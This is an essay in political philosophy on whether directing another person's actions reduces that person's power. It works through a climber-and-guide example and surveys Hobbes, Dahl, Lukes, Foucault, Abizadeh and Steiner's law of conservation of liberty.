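# Does directing another person's actions always reduce that person's power?

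## The claim and the words needed to judge it

Directing someone means deciding what that person does, through an order, a rule, an instruction, or advice that the person routinely follows. Managers direct employees, doctors direct patients, and conductors direct orchestras, often with the agreement of the people they direct. A common view is that direction still reduces those people's power, because they no longer make the decisions that the director makes. This view bears on several older disputes in political philosophy about what power is, what could give anyone a right to command, and what is bad about having a master.

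### A climber and her guide

A woman wants to climb a mountain that is beyond her skill. She hires a guide and promises, before they set out, to do what he says while they are on the rope. He picks the route and sets the pace. An hour below the summit, he tells her they are turning round because he doesn't like the cloud building in the west. She thinks the weather will hold, but she turns round anyway.

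A climber promised to follow her guide's instructions, and when he told her to go down, she did, although she wanted to go up. Her brother thinks she obviously lost power, because she followed the guide's decision instead of her own. Her usual climbing partner finds this absurd, because without the guide she would never have got near the summit or crossed a ridge that was beyond her alone. A friend who practises law thinks both of them overlook that she set up the arrangement herself, since she chose the guide, made the promise, and could have changed her mind at the hut door. Her daughter cares less about the ridge or the agreement than about her mother taking orders from a man half her age.

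None of these people has the facts wrong. They disagree because they mean different things by "power": the brother means control over one decision, the climbing partner means the ability to get to places, the lawyer means the ability to bind oneself, and the daughter means rank. Ordinary usage slightly favours the brother and the daughter. *The four dimensions of power* (2020) notes a tendency in everyday speech to equate power with its malign form, and according to *Conversation analysis and power*, writers mostly use "power over" as a synonym for domination. Once "he had power over her" sounds like an accusation, it is awkward to add that she benefited.

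### The vocabulary

Power-to is an agent's ability to bring about outcomes. Thomas Hobbes had this in mind when he defined power as a person's present means "to obtain some future apparent Good", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) treats as a classic statement of the idea. A climber who can lead a hard pitch has a power-to even if no one else is on the mountain. Gilabert, in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, ties the idea to particular outcomes: an agent has power with respect to an outcome to the extent that she can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. This power comes in degrees, and one person can have more of it than another over one outcome and less over the next. A claim about how much power someone has is therefore incomplete until it specifies an outcome. A person's option set is all the outcomes she can bring about at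 a given time. At dawn, without a guide, the climber's option set includes walking the valley paths but not reaching the summit.

Power-over is an agent's ability to get another agent to act, or to affect what that other agent can do. The guide has it when he calls the retreat, and he would pass Robert Dahl's test of getting someone to do what she would not otherwise do. Philosophers disagree about how power-over relates to power-to. Some treat power-over as one ability among others, the ability to impose one's will, while others think the word "power" simply has two meanings. *Some reflections on the power to/power over debate* (2017) calls a recent exchange on the subject inconclusive. A reader can probably judge the climber's case without settling that dispute, as long as it is clear at each step whether power-over or power-to is meant.

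Power-with is an ability to bring about outcomes that depends on the assistance of others. For example, two people roped together can cross a glacier that neither should cross alone. Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, argues that power-with and power-over are not mutually exclusive and that each can ground the other. That seems right in mountaineering, where a guide's authority over the other climber is part of what enables the two to reach the top together.

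The lawyer's point needs a different notion, normative power, which is the ability to change rights and duties by an act meant to change them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) gives promising and consenting as examples. By promising, I put myself under a duty, and by consenting, I give someone a permission he lacked. When the climber lets the guide tighten her harness, her consent distinguishes his act from a stranger's grabbing at her waist. Agreed direction is direction that the directed person has consented to, whether or not she can withdraw her consent. The climber's promise at the hut made the guide's orders agreed direction.

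Authority is a right to direct someone, real or merely claimed, which gives that person a reason to comply because the director said so. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff defined obedience in these terms, as doing something because another person said to do it. The climber treats the guide as an authority if she turns round because he said so, but not if she turns round because she too dislikes the cloud. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes this practical authority from theoretical authority, which gives reasons for belief. The guide exercises practical authority when he says "keep left" and theoretical authority when he says "that slope is about to slide." The two can be hard to separate in practice, since a climber who acts on every one of the guide's opinions without question is under his direction even if he never gives an order.

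Domination has a technical sense in republican political theory, a tradition that starts from the Roman contrast between the free person and the slave. A person is dominated when someone else has a power to interfere with their choices that they don't control, even if the other person never uses it. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, counts four things as interference with a choice: removing an option, replacing it with a different one (by attaching a penalty, say), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening any of these. In his example, an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government lets her speak at election time, so she speaks only with his permission. Power-over is a broader concept. *Reconceptualizing solidarity as power from below*, following the philosopher Amy Allen, treats domination as an unjust kind of power-over, and holds that power-over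 is not always bad in itself. The number of orders a guide gives therefore doesn't show whether he dominates anyone, because that depends on what holds him in check.

Subordination is standing below another person in a hierarchy of power, authority or regard. An apprentice who must call her employer "sir" while he calls her by her first name is subordinate to him in regard, whatever else she can do. Pettit takes the idea from Niko Kolodny, a philosopher who thinks inferiority to others is the deeper complaint behind talk of domination. As Pettit reports the view, subordination has to register with the people involved, in that the stronger party exercises or welcomes the greater power or the weaker party submits to it. Domination does not have to register with them, so a person can learn only years later that someone had her at his mercy.

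Autonomy is governing one's own life by one's own judgement and values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes it as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own, and that are not the product of manipulation or other distorting forces. A person can have a lot of autonomy and little power, or the reverse. A prisoner who keeps to her convictions has few options but a good deal of autonomy, while an heir whose adviser has flattered him into wanting whatever the adviser wants has little autonomy despite his many options. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes procedural, substantive and relational accounts of what autonomy requires. Roughly, autonomy depends on how the person came to hold her motives in a procedural account, also on what those motives are in a substantive account, and especially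 on the relationships in which she formed them in a relational account.

### Having power and using it

All morning the guide says almost nothing, because the climber happens to go where he would have sent her. He still has power over her during those hours if power is "a potentiality, not an actuality", as Steven Lukes, one of the main theorists of power, came to hold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on feminist perspectives, Lukes had earlier resisted defining power as an ability because that definition hides the fact that people exercise power over other people. The later view fits the guide better. If he had power only while giving orders, it could not explain why she glances back at him before each turn even when he is silent.

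The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives a similar workplace example. A boss who can fire people at will has never threatened one particular employee, but she does whatever he asks because she has watched him fire others. His power affects how she acts even though he has not used it on her.

The distinction also matters for the climber's own power. The lawyer is right that she exercised a power when she promised, but she may not have kept it. Some abilities remain after use, such as the ability to speak, while others are used up. A man who spends his last banknote has exercised his purchasing power and has none left. A promise seems to be a mixed case, because she can still make other promises but is no longer free to turn left on the glacier without breaking this one. Agreeing could therefore have been a use of her power and still have left her with less of it.

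### Four claims in one

The statement that directing a person always reduces their power combines at least four claims. Each needs a name, because an argument that refutes one often seems to refute them all.

| Name | What is supposed to hold in every case of direction | What a counterexample would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer claim | Over the matter directed, the directed person loses exactly as much power as the director gains | A case where the loss and the gain differ in size |
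| Choice claim | The directed person loses some power over the directed choice | A case where she has as much power over that very choice as before |
| Balance claim | The directed person ends up with less power on the whole | A case where, counting everything, she has as much as before or more |
| Standing claim | The directed person's standing falls | A case where her standing stays where it was or rises |

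The transfer claim treats power as zero-sum, meaning that every gain is matched by an equal loss to others. Power is variable-sum if everyone can gain together or lose together. The zero-sum view appears in *Commoning the governance*, which describes power-over as a zero-sum game in which more power for some leads to less for others. The transfer claim is also the most demanding of the four because it specifies the size of the loss as well as its existence.

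The brother makes the choice claim, and it has more support than the climbing partner allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on authority describes the consent theory of political authority, in which a person who consents to be ruled gives the ruler a power to impose duties on her and transfers some of her own original normative power to regulate her life. A guide is not a government, but the same structure applies well enough, so she did transfer some of that power to her guide at the hut.

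That doesn't support the balance claim, though people often use it as an argument for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* mentions accounts that ground the duty to obey the law in the fact that obeying it enhances our ability to do what we have reason to do. Someone who accepts such an account can grant that obedience takes some choices away from people and still hold that they gain more than they lose. The difficulty with the balance claim is the word "whole". Weighing the gain of a ridge against the loss of the decision to turn round requires a common measure, and it isn't clear that there is one. If she gained some options and lost none, no common measure would be needed.

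The daughter is making the standing claim. It is partly about power, since hierarchies of power are among the things that make one person another's inferior, but rank can also change independently of power. A courtier may gain wealth and influence by serving a king while losing everyone's respect, including his own. Kolodny holds that such asymmetries are less bad, or not bad at all, when something tempers them, for instance when they are brief, limited to a few matters or easy to escape. The climber's day on the rope meets all three conditions, at least until she is on the glacier. A stubborn defender of the standing claim could reply that her standing still fell, even if the fall was harmless.

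### What "always" commits a claim to

Each of the four is a universal claim, so a single sound counterexample refutes it, however many conscripts and servants did lose power. The claim that direction *necessarily* reduces power is even easier to refute, because it also covers cases that have never occurred, and a coherent invented counterexample is therefore enough. The claim that direction *always* reduces power could still be true merely because of how people happen to have treated one another so far.

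A sound counterexample must meet two conditions. First, it must involve real direction. If a climber weighs her guide's opinions and sometimes rejects them, the guide is only advising her. Second, it must show no loss of the particular power that the claim is about. The climbing partner example fails the second condition. The climber crossed a ridge she could not have crossed alone, which is some initial evidence against the balance claim, but it has no bearing on whether she lost control of the decision to turn back.

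For the same reason, refuting one of the claims generally doesn't refute the others. Suppose the guide gained more power over the route than the person being guided gave up, because she could hardly have chosen a sensible route herself. The transfer claim is then false, but she may still have lost some power over the choice, or some standing. But if she lost no power over the directed choice while the guide gained some, the choice claim and the transfer claim are both false.

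A counterexample also does not show how common such cases are. Even if none of the four claims is necessarily true, all four could still describe most jobs accurately.

### The order of the questions

Gilabert offers fifteen questions to ask about any power, beginning with who holds it and over whom. For direction, a judge can manage with seven, in this order:

1. Which power is at issue?
2. Does that power have a fixed total?
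3. What could the directed person do before the direction began, and what can she do under it?
4. If she agreed, was the agreement valid?
5. Who controls the director?
6. Whose judgement and whose action is the result?
7. Who else does the arrangement affect?

People tend to start with the fourth. The lawyer says that the climber agreed, and the brother answers that she still couldn't go up. They can go on like this without resolving anything, because consent bears on whether the guide wronged her, while the brother is talking about what she could do. Gilabert warns that people who work with narrow definitions of power will often talk past each other, as these two do. If they had first agreed on which power they meant, they might have found nothing to argue about.

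The question of whether the total amount of power is fixed has to precede any comparison of the climber's power before and after. Someone who assumes that the total is fixed will infer that she lost power because the guide gained it, without examining her situation. The comparison comes before the question of whether her promise was valid, since nobody can tell whether she knew what she was giving up until it is clear what that was. Control of the director needs a separate question because a valid promise at six in the morning doesn't settle whether anything restrains the guide at noon.

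Those answers determine whose act the retreat was. If the promise was sound and the guide was answerable to her, she may have been carrying out her own plan when she went down. If he had frightened her into promising, it seems more like she gave in to him. Other people come last because considering them can change a verdict that was correct for her alone. Suppose so many climbers hire guides that the hut warden starts turning away anyone who arrives without one. This shrinks the next climber's option set, even though she didn't agree to any of it.

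## What counts as power over someone

Anyone who says that the guide had power over the climber is relying on some definition of power, usually without having chosen it. Some definitions say that a person under someone's power loses something, so using one of them settles the argument in the brother's favor before anyone examines what happened on the mountain. Other definitions leave open whether she lost anything, so someone has to examine what happened to find out.

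### Hobbes on both sides

Thomas Hobbes defined both kinds of power. In *The Elements of Law* (1640), he argued that one man's power hinders the effects of another's, so that power is simply "the excess of the power of one above that of another". Equal powers cancel out when opposed. Eleven years later, in chapter 10 of *Leviathan*, he gave the definition given earlier in this section, present means to a future good, which doesn't mention anybody else. Abizadeh finds it pleasantly ironic that two rival traditions of thinking about power can both quote Hobbes.

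Suppose we could score people's means, and the climber has 3 while the guide has 7. When they rope up, each can do things that neither could do alone, so her score rises to 6 and his to 11. Both have gained power by the *Leviathan* definition. By the earlier definition she has lost some, because she was 4 behind him and is now 5 behind. No arrangement could give both of them more power in the earlier sense, since her lead over him is his lead over her with the sign changed. The transfer claim therefore follows from the earlier definition, whatever happens on the climb.

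*Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?* (Read 2011) stresses how much the *Leviathan* definition leaves open, since it counts both eloquence and money spent in a free exchange as power. Read thinks Hobbes chose neutral wording to prepare his readers for the shock of seeing what people like themselves do when good things are scarce and nobody can enforce the law. In those conditions one person's power tends to come at another's expense, because nobody is safe and striking first is an advantage. But that is a claim about how people behave in certain conditions, so, unlike with the definition in *The Elements of Law*, someone could reasonably doubt that it holds in a mountain hut where people trust each other and have signed a contract.

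### Resistance, and what someone would otherwise do

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out his own will despite resistance. *Power and Integrated Health Care* also quotes the end of his sentence, "regardless of the basis on which this probability rests". Under this definition, it doesn't matter whether the guide's power rests on his knowledge of the glacier or on the threat of force.

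The climber didn't resist, but Weber's definition can still apply to her, because it concerns what the guide is in a position to do, including what would have happened if she had resisted. If she had sat down in the snow, he could have argued with her or threatened to leave, but that might not have worked, and he couldn't have carried her down. So although he chose nearly every step she took that day, he may have had rather little power over her in Weber's sense. The definition covers only cases in which one person would lose a clash of wills, which are the cases where the choice claim looks strongest. It leaves out much of the direction that people agree to.

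Under Robert Dahl's 1957 formula, the test that the guide passed earlier, A has power over B if A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. The formula doesn't include resistance, and Read points out that it doesn't require B to act against her own preferences or interests. By this formula, a conscientious teacher has power over her pupils, and so does a blackmailer over his victim.

Taken literally, the formula also counts some odd cases as power. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, describes an aspiring leader who orders her would-be subjects to march and gets a loud refusal. They would not otherwise have shouted, so she did get them to do something, but it would be strange to call this an exercise of her power. Abizadeh's remedy is a "welcome test", under which someone wields power only over outcomes that he himself welcomes, whether or not anyone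 else does. If the guide's nagging had provoked the climber into racing for the summit against his wishes, he would have caused the race without exercising any power over her.

### How measurement brought conflict in

Many of the people who worked with Dahl's formula treated power as a matter of winning and losing, which is a little puzzling if the formula is neutral. Read attributes this to their need to measure power. In the "faces of power" debate of the 1960s and 1970s, American political scientists argued about whether a ruling elite ran the country. To apply the formula, they had to know what B would otherwise have done, which nobody can observe. Nearly everyone in the debate assumed that B, left alone, would do what B preferred or what was in B's real interest. They therefore looked for evidence of power in cases where B acted against one or the other. The political scientist Nelson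 Polsby thought an open conflict was the nearest thing available to an experiment. Dahl himself held that a ruling elite would have to be a group whose preferences conflicted with other people's and regularly prevailed.

A researcher who studied mountain guides by looking only at their disagreements with clients would record the retreat but miss the ridge crossing. At the ridge, the guide told the climber where to put her feet, and she put them where she otherwise would not have. By Dahl's wording, that was power over her, but she wanted to cross, so there was no conflict to observe. The researcher would find that any guide has power over a client whenever the client doesn't get her way.

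Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, complains more generally that political scientists kept offering conditions for detecting power as though they were an account of what power is. Parietti also thinks that Dahl's formula is circular, because "can get B to" just means "has the power to get B to". That seems right. We can still use a circular formula to sort cases, but not to decide whether loss is part of what power is, because the formula presupposes that we already know what power is.

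### Lukes's two definitions

Dahl's critics tied power to conflict even more closely than he did. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that power has a second face, which is keeping awkward issues from coming up for decision. They reserved the word "power" for conflicts in which someone threatens severe sanctions, and called everything else "influence". By this standard, a guide who threatens nobody has only influence, even if his clients do everything he says.

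Steven Lukes added a third face of power in 1974. He defined A's power over B as A's affecting B "in a manner contrary to B's interests", and he thought the most effective use of power was to shape what people want so that no conflict arises. A guide can do this by flattering a client into longer and more expensive routes every season, until she asks for them herself. Someone who looked only for thwarted preferences would find nothing wrong.

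But under this definition, if the cloud in the west turned out to be a storm and the guide's order saved the climber's life, he had no power over her when he gave it, because he did her good. This is hard to accept, since she was doing what he told her against her own inclination. The definition also doesn't quite support critics of direction, because harming someone's interests isn't the same as reducing her power. A guide who talks her into a dull route has done her a small disservice, but she can still do everything she could do before.

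According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on feminist perspectives, Lukes claimed at the time that Dahl's view, Bachrach and Baratz's, and his own were all versions of this one conception. Read disagrees about Dahl. I think Read is right about Dahl's formula, which doesn't mention interests, even if Lukes was close to the truth about the research that followed it.

In 2005 Lukes gave up his earlier definition and redefined social power as an agent's ability to bring about significant effects by furthering their own interests or affecting those of others, "whether positively or negatively". He now used "domination" for what he had earlier called power, and treated it as a special case. This differs from the republican sense of the word, since domination in Lukes's sense always harms someone's interests. Pamela Pansardi notes in *Power to and power over* (2012) that Lukes only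 partly revised his view, coming to accept that some power over people benefits them, or at least does them no harm.

Read guesses that Lukes changed his mind because the old definition worked against his own politics. To end their oppression, oppressed people need power over their oppressors and some power over one another. A strike committee, for example, has to be able to tell pickets where to stand. If all power harms the people under it, the committee is harming its own pickets, and the best a successful revolt could achieve is a change of dominators. Someone who wants to end domination therefore has to allow for power that isn't domination, which is a good reason to revise the definition whether or not it was Lukes's reason.

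### Foucault and the people who could do otherwise

The French philosopher Michel Foucault is sometimes cited in support of the view that directing people doesn't always reduce their power. His late essay *The Subject and Power* describes the exercise of power as acting on the actions of others, which is possible only when they have more than one course of action open to them. Foucault distinguished this from physical constraint, such as keeping a man in chains. The guide who says "we're going down" exercises power in this sense, because the climber could sit down in the snow instead. If he tied her up and lowered her down the mountain, he would be using physical constraint.

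Read, by contrast, thinks Foucault accepted the conclusion that Lukes shrank from, that one set of dominators can only give way to another, and treated power as zero-sum throughout. Foucault's work contains support for both readings. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry separates two strands in it, one about people exercising power over others and one in which power is a "multiplicity of force relations" that constitutes people and their social world. Talk of opposing forces does sound like a struggle in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

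Foucault's condition that people under power could act otherwise doesn't refute Read. The victim of an armed robber can refuse to hand over her purse, but the robber has made refusing much worse for her. Someone under power in Foucault's sense may therefore have lost a great deal, lost nothing, or gained, and we can't tell which from the fact that she had a choice.

If power helps to make people who they are, as the second strand holds, there may be no climber untouched by power to compare with the climber on the rope. Some critics have worried that resistance would then be impossible too, but Allen argues in *Rethinking resistance* that this doesn't follow. Someone judging whether the climber has lost power can again make a more limited comparison, between what she can do on the rope and what she could do the day before, when her parents and teachers had already shaped her.

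### Assistance, resistance and patients

Abizadeh offers an explanation for why so many writers think all social power is power over others. They follow Weber in assuming that social power has to overcome resistance, and then confuse having power over a person with having power despite that person's resistance. Either can exist without the other. Winning an election despite a rival's best efforts doesn't entitle a candidate to tell him what to do, while the guide tells his client what to do all day without any resistance from her.

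He offers an analysis with four variables in place of the Weberian picture. An agent's social power is her capacity, within a given social context, to bring about certain outcomes with the assistance of some agents and despite the resistance of others. Either group may be empty. People can assist through a joint action that both parties intend, or by merely coordinating with each other, strategically or otherwise.

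For the retreat, we might fill in the four places with the guiding profession, the contract and the promise at the hut as the context, and both of them getting back before the weather turns as the outcome. The climber assists by walking down, and nobody resists, since disagreeing with the guide isn't resisting him. If she had refused to move, she would have been resisting instead of assisting, and he would probably have lost the capacity to get them both down. He therefore had much more power with her help than he would have had against her resistance. For the ridge, she has the capacity and he assists. None of the four places is for a loss, so anyone who thinks she lost power still has to show it.

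Kolodny (2023), in *Partners and Patients*, objects that this analysis makes all of an agent's power social. For example, a woman scrambling up a boulder alone has a capacity to effect an outcome with nobody's assistance and despite nobody's resistance, so the analysis could count her power as social. Kolodny also proposes dropping resistance from the definition. He defines social power as the capacity to effect an outcome with the assistance of some people, "thereby affecting" others, whom he calls patients in the philosophical sense of those who are acted upon.

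In Kolodny's version, the climber is both a partner in the retreat, because the guide needs her to walk, and a patient, because her day ends an hour short of the summit. Abizadeh's version lists her only as a helper and leaves out that she wanted to go up, so I think Kolodny's is better for judging direction. It includes what happened to her without implying that it was good or bad for her. It can also count people who were never on the rope as patients, such as a husband who has been waiting at the hut.

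The disadvantage of Kolodny's sense of social power is that it includes many ways of affecting people that aren't direction. A guide who finishes the soup at the hut affects his client without directing her. For the guide to direct the client, the outcome he brings about must also be something the client does.

Neither version implies that power over a person is bad for her, and Abizadeh says explicitly in his later paper that people may welcome or benefit from being under such power. He also extends the idea of power to cases in which the powerful do nothing. For example, a mafia godfather's henchmen guess what he wants and do it before he has said a word. The political theorists Brian Barry and Keith Dowding would call someone who benefits in this way lucky, but Abizadeh calls him powerful, because the most powerful people don't have to ask. If a guide hardly speaks all morning, whether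 he has power over his client may depend on why she goes the right way. If she is trying to anticipate his wishes, he seems to have a lesser form of the godfather's power, but if she just happens to like the same route, luck seems the better word.

### One concept or two

The brother talks about power over the climber, and her climbing partner talks about her power to reach places. Pansardi thinks power-over and power-to are two aspects of a single thing, social power. Philosophers usually treat power-over as a relation between people and power-to as something an individual has, but Pansardi answers that power-to depends on social relations as well. The climber's power to reach the summit depends on a guide she can hire and on other people not standing in her way.

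Peter Morriss, whose book *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* defends the view that power is a capacity to effect outcomes, was unconvinced. He agreed that we depend on one another and thought this worth saying, but he took it to be a fact about how people get their abilities, which doesn't change what "power" means. He also thought that power-over needed a narrower definition. In one of his examples, someone has enough money to buy either of two sellers' cars, but not both. It's easy to describe her power to buy a car, but much harder to say what power she has over each seller.

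Morriss and Pansardi have a smaller disagreement that is more useful for the guide case. Morriss distinguishes ability, which covers what a person could do if certain conditions held, from ableness, which covers what she can do as things stand. The climber had the ability to cross the ridge with a guide long before she met one, but she gained the ableness when he agreed to take her. Pansardi would drop the term "ableness" because she thinks it coincides with power as she defines it. The option set described in the previous section is close to what Morriss calls ableness.

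Parietti sides with Morriss on the main point and goes further by arguing that if power over someone isn't a power to obtain or prevent anything, it isn't power at all. *Some reflections on the power to/power over debate* is an attempt to find a position in between. The two opponents, Morriss and Pansardi, have also written a chapter together, *Power*, which lists "being in another's power" as a topic alongside power to and power over. The phrase describes the climber on the glacier quite well, since the guide could abandon her there even if it would never occur to him.

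I doubt it matters much in her case whether there are two concepts of power or one with two aspects. Either way, the guide had power over her at the ridge and she had the power to cross it. *Navigating Dynamic Power Relations in Patient Involvement* reports something similar from universities, where researchers kept control of projects to satisfy regulators while also trying to increase what the patients who worked with them could do. The study found these kinds of power in the same situation, which counts against the idea that one has to decrease before another can increase. However, it relies on the researchers' own accounts, and the patients might have described the arrangement less favorably.

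### Winning by definition

Here is an argument that the brother might find attractive:

1. To have power over someone is to affect her against her interests.
2. The guide had power over the climber, because he got her to turn round.
3. So the guide affected her against her interests.

The argument seems to work only because "power" changes meaning between the first line, which uses Lukes's 1974 definition, and the second, which uses Dahl's. Under Lukes's definition, getting her to turn round isn't enough for power. The brother also has to show that turning round was bad for her, which is what he was trying to prove. Under Dahl's definition, the first line is false.

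The climbing partner could cheat in the same way, by using "power" only for what people achieve together and calling everything nastier "force" or "violence". Hannah Arendt drew her distinctions roughly along these lines, and Jürgen Habermas objected that they exclude cases in which one person imposes his will on another. Under such a definition, power never hurts anyone, so people who have been hurt need another word for what happened to them.

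In a less obvious version, which Read describes, theorists use "power" for the parts of a relationship in which people conflict, and terms such as "exchange" or "influence" for the parts in which they cooperate. The retreat then counts as power, and the ridge counts as a service the climber paid for. If we add up the power in her day, we find only losses, because we have classified the gains as something else.

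Definitions are still useful because they can settle which facts are relevant, but they can't settle whether she could have crossed the ridge alone or whether the guide was right about the cloud. Parietti says a definition shouldn't prejudge the moral questions about power, and Gilabert likewise wants one that lets people argue about them.

The choice of definition depends on why we need concepts of power at all, a question that Morriss asked and that Hayward and Lukes (2012) take up in *Nobody to shoot*. Abizadeh gives three answers: we want to know whom it would be useful to have power over, whom to blame, and how to judge a society by the way it distributes power. An inspector looking for abusive guides might do well with Lukes's 1974 definition. But getting used to such a definition may have a drawback. Karlberg and Smith (2026), in *Rethinking Power and Resistance*, think that the idea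 of power as a contest is deeply entrenched in Western thought and has narrowed debates about how to change society, and they argue for a broader idea of power.

*Power and Luck* (2012) asks whether people who disagree about the legitimacy of what the powerful do could still share an analysis of who has power. They would need to share one to judge whether being directed reduces a person's power. The brother and the climbing partner need a definition under which either of them could be wrong, and power-over, as defined at the start, is one. To check whether a claim is true only by definition, they can replace the word with its definition. "Whoever can affect her against her interests can affect her against her interests" is true whatever happens, but "Whoever can get her to act leaves her able to do less" might be false, and they would have to compare what she could do before and after.

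## Whether the total amount of power is fixed

The transfer claim, that the climber lost exactly as much power as the guide gained, applies the very old idea that the total amount of power is fixed. Read cites Benedict Anderson, a scholar of Southeast Asia, who found this idea in old Javanese thought. In that view, the universe holds a constant quantity of power, so a ruler can gather it in one place only by draining it from another. Anderson thinks even Europeans probably didn't question the idea until the Industrial Revolution.

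### Contests, rank and war

Some things are in fixed supply. Two teams racing to be first up an unclimbed peak can't both succeed. Sociologists use the term "positional goods" for things like fame and status, which people enjoy because they have more of them than others do. Read mentions an odd exception. If two climbers each privately think they are the better one, both can enjoy feeling superior as long as nothing makes them test it and neither sets out to prove it.

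War is the clearest case of a fixed total. The military theorist Carl von Clausewitz held that whatever helps one side in a war harms the other equally. Realists in international relations theory extend this to peacetime. The realist Robert Gilpin wrote that "one state's gain of power is by necessity another's loss". He granted that two states can both grow richer, but he thought that what matters politically is which one pulls ahead. Machiavelli allowed that the Senate and people of Rome could gain power together, but only by conquering others, who bore the loss.

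Read points out that the realists must also assume that a state's power today, even in peacetime, depends on its chance of winning a future war. Leaving draws aside, two states' chances of winning the same war can't both go up, so this assumption implies that the total amount of power is fixed. But the assumption is doubtful. David Baldwin, a critic of the realists, argued that nobody has power in general, only power over particular people, in particular matters, by particular means. An army that could win a war may be worse than useless in a quarrel about exchange rates. Baldwin also noted that two people's abilities to get each other to do things can grow at the same time. For example, after ten seasons together, a guide can get his client to turn back with a nod, and she can get him to stay out an extra day.

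The climber's brother could limit his claim to who has the last word on whether she turns round. Only one person can have it, so if she had it at the hut and the guide has it on the glacier, he gained what she lost. That seems right, but having the last word on a question isn't the same as having power over the outcome. On her own, the climber had the last word on whether to try for the summit and could make sure she didn't reach it, but she couldn't have got there whatever she decided. Once they were on the rope, the guide could decide whether she reached the summit as long as she kept walking, and she could still prevent it by sitting down in the snow. So part of what he gained was an ability she never had and so couldn't have lost.

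### Steiner's law of conservation of liberty

Someone who still believes in a fixed total could answer that the missing loss must have turned up somewhere else. The political philosopher Hillel Steiner has an argument of this kind about freedom, in *An Essay on Rights* (1994). It goes roughly like this:

1. A person is unfree to do something only if another person's action makes it impossible.
2. She is free to do it if she possesses the physical things that it requires, or would possess them if she chose to do it.
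3. If she lacks one of those things, other people have it.
4. So when one person is free to do a particular act, other people are unfree to do it.
5. So every gain in one person's freedom comes with a matching gain in other people's unfreedom, and the total stays the same.

In *The Analytical Foundations of Justice*, Simmonds (1995) gives the second step as Steiner's definition of freedom. The third step comes from a reconstruction in *Escape from Leviathan and the Nature of Liberty* (2006). A "particular act" here is a specific act, such as taking this can from this refrigerator at six this evening, rather than a type of act, such as drinking beer, which millions of people can do at once. Steiner thinks that only one person at a time can be free to do a given particular act.

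*Comments on Hillel Steiner's Essay on Rights* (1996), a review of the book, quotes an example in which Steiner denies that being able to fetch a beer from the refrigerator makes us freer than the people of classical Athens, who couldn't. His neighbour also has a refrigerator and won't let him near it. Each new can of beer gives its owner a freedom and everyone else an unfreedom. Steiner concludes that there is "no such thing as an absolute loss of (or gain in) individual liberty", and he calls this the law of conservation of liberty.

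Suppose we measure a person's liberty as her share of all the particular acts that somebody is free to do. If three people at the hut have two flasks of tea each, each person is free to drink two of the six, or a third. If the warden gives everyone two more flasks, each is free to drink four of twelve, which is still a third. By this measure nobody's liberty has risen, although they all have twice as much tea. Shares can't rise for everybody, just as leads over others can't under Hobbes's earlier definition of power.

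### Replies to Steiner

Carter (1999), in *A measure of freedom*, observes that liberals who talk of equalising, increasing or maximising freedom assume that it can be measured. If Steiner is right, only equalising makes sense as a goal for society as a whole, because the total can't be increased. As the 1996 review notes, this spares Steiner from having to answer people who want to invade someone's liberty to raise the total.

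But it also has implausible consequences. *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3* discusses the abolition of slavery in the United States, which freed about 12 percent of the population. If liberty is conserved, abolition didn't add to the country's freedom, because other people lost as much as the former slaves gained. Steiner can still condemn slavery for the way it distributed freedom, but most people would also want to say that abolition increased the total.

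The first step of the argument is also open to doubt. Simmonds points out that the Athenians couldn't take beer from the refrigerator of the Vice-Chancellor of Cambridge University either. They seem to have had all of our inabilities and fewer of our abilities, which sounds like less freedom. Steiner would presumably reply that no person was stopping them, but Simmonds thinks this assumes what Steiner needs to prove, that only other people can make someone unfree. The review similarly objects that a man who accidentally locks himself in a cell is no more able to go to the theatre than if a jailer had locked him in. *Freedom and its Distribution* (Schmidt 2013) defends an account that equates freedom with ability, on which the Athenians were unfree to take the beer.

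We can answer the question about power without settling what freedom is. A refrigerator or an ice axe adds to someone's power-to, whether or not anyone was obstructing them before, so power could grow even if the total amount of liberty stayed the same.

The fourth step has a different problem. Steiner says that Boris Becker and John McEnroe were both free to compete at Wimbledon in 1990 but can't both have been free to win. The review replies that each was free to concede the match, since neither prevented the other from conceding, even though they couldn't both have done it. Kramer (2003) argues that we can't know whether someone was free to do something until we know how other people would have acted if she had tried. If two polite passengers would each have let the other take the last seat on a bus, then either could have had it by trying to take it. By Steiner's own second step, both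 were free to take the seat, and neither passenger's freedom reduced the other's.

Steiner also counts acts whether or not anyone has a right to do them. Bader, in *Liberty and justice*, agrees that if we count that way, owners are free at the expense of non-owners. On what he calls a moralised account, only the acts that a person has a right to do count towards her freedom, so stopping a thief from taking a flask doesn't make the thief less free. Such an account wouldn't be much use for measuring power, because a climber who has promised not to go left may have no right to go left but is as able to go that way as before.

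Steiner's argument might not help the brother anyway. Its first step is that a person loses freedom only when someone makes an act impossible, and the guide only told the climber to turn round. Unless he was ready to hold her back, or to refuse her the rope where she couldn't have managed without it, she was still free to go on and lost no liberty that he could have gained. Most direction that people agree to works through orders and advice, so even if liberty is conserved, that doesn't show that anyone loses anything by being directed.

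### Mills, Parsons and the bank

In *The Power Elite* (1956), the sociologist C. Wright Mills argued that real power in America was passing to a small, privileged and irresponsible class. Another sociologist, Talcott Parsons, replied the following year. He disputed some of the facts, and he also thought Mills was wrong to treat power only as a means for one group to get what it wants by stopping another from getting what it wants. Read thinks Parsons was mainly responsible for introducing the terms "zero-sum" and "power over" to the literature.

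Parsons compared power with wealth. If I own a field, you don't, so who gets what always matters. But people also have to produce wealth before they can divide it, and we couldn't explain why some countries are richer than others by studying only how wealth is divided. Parsons thought that societies also produce power to pursue goals their members share.

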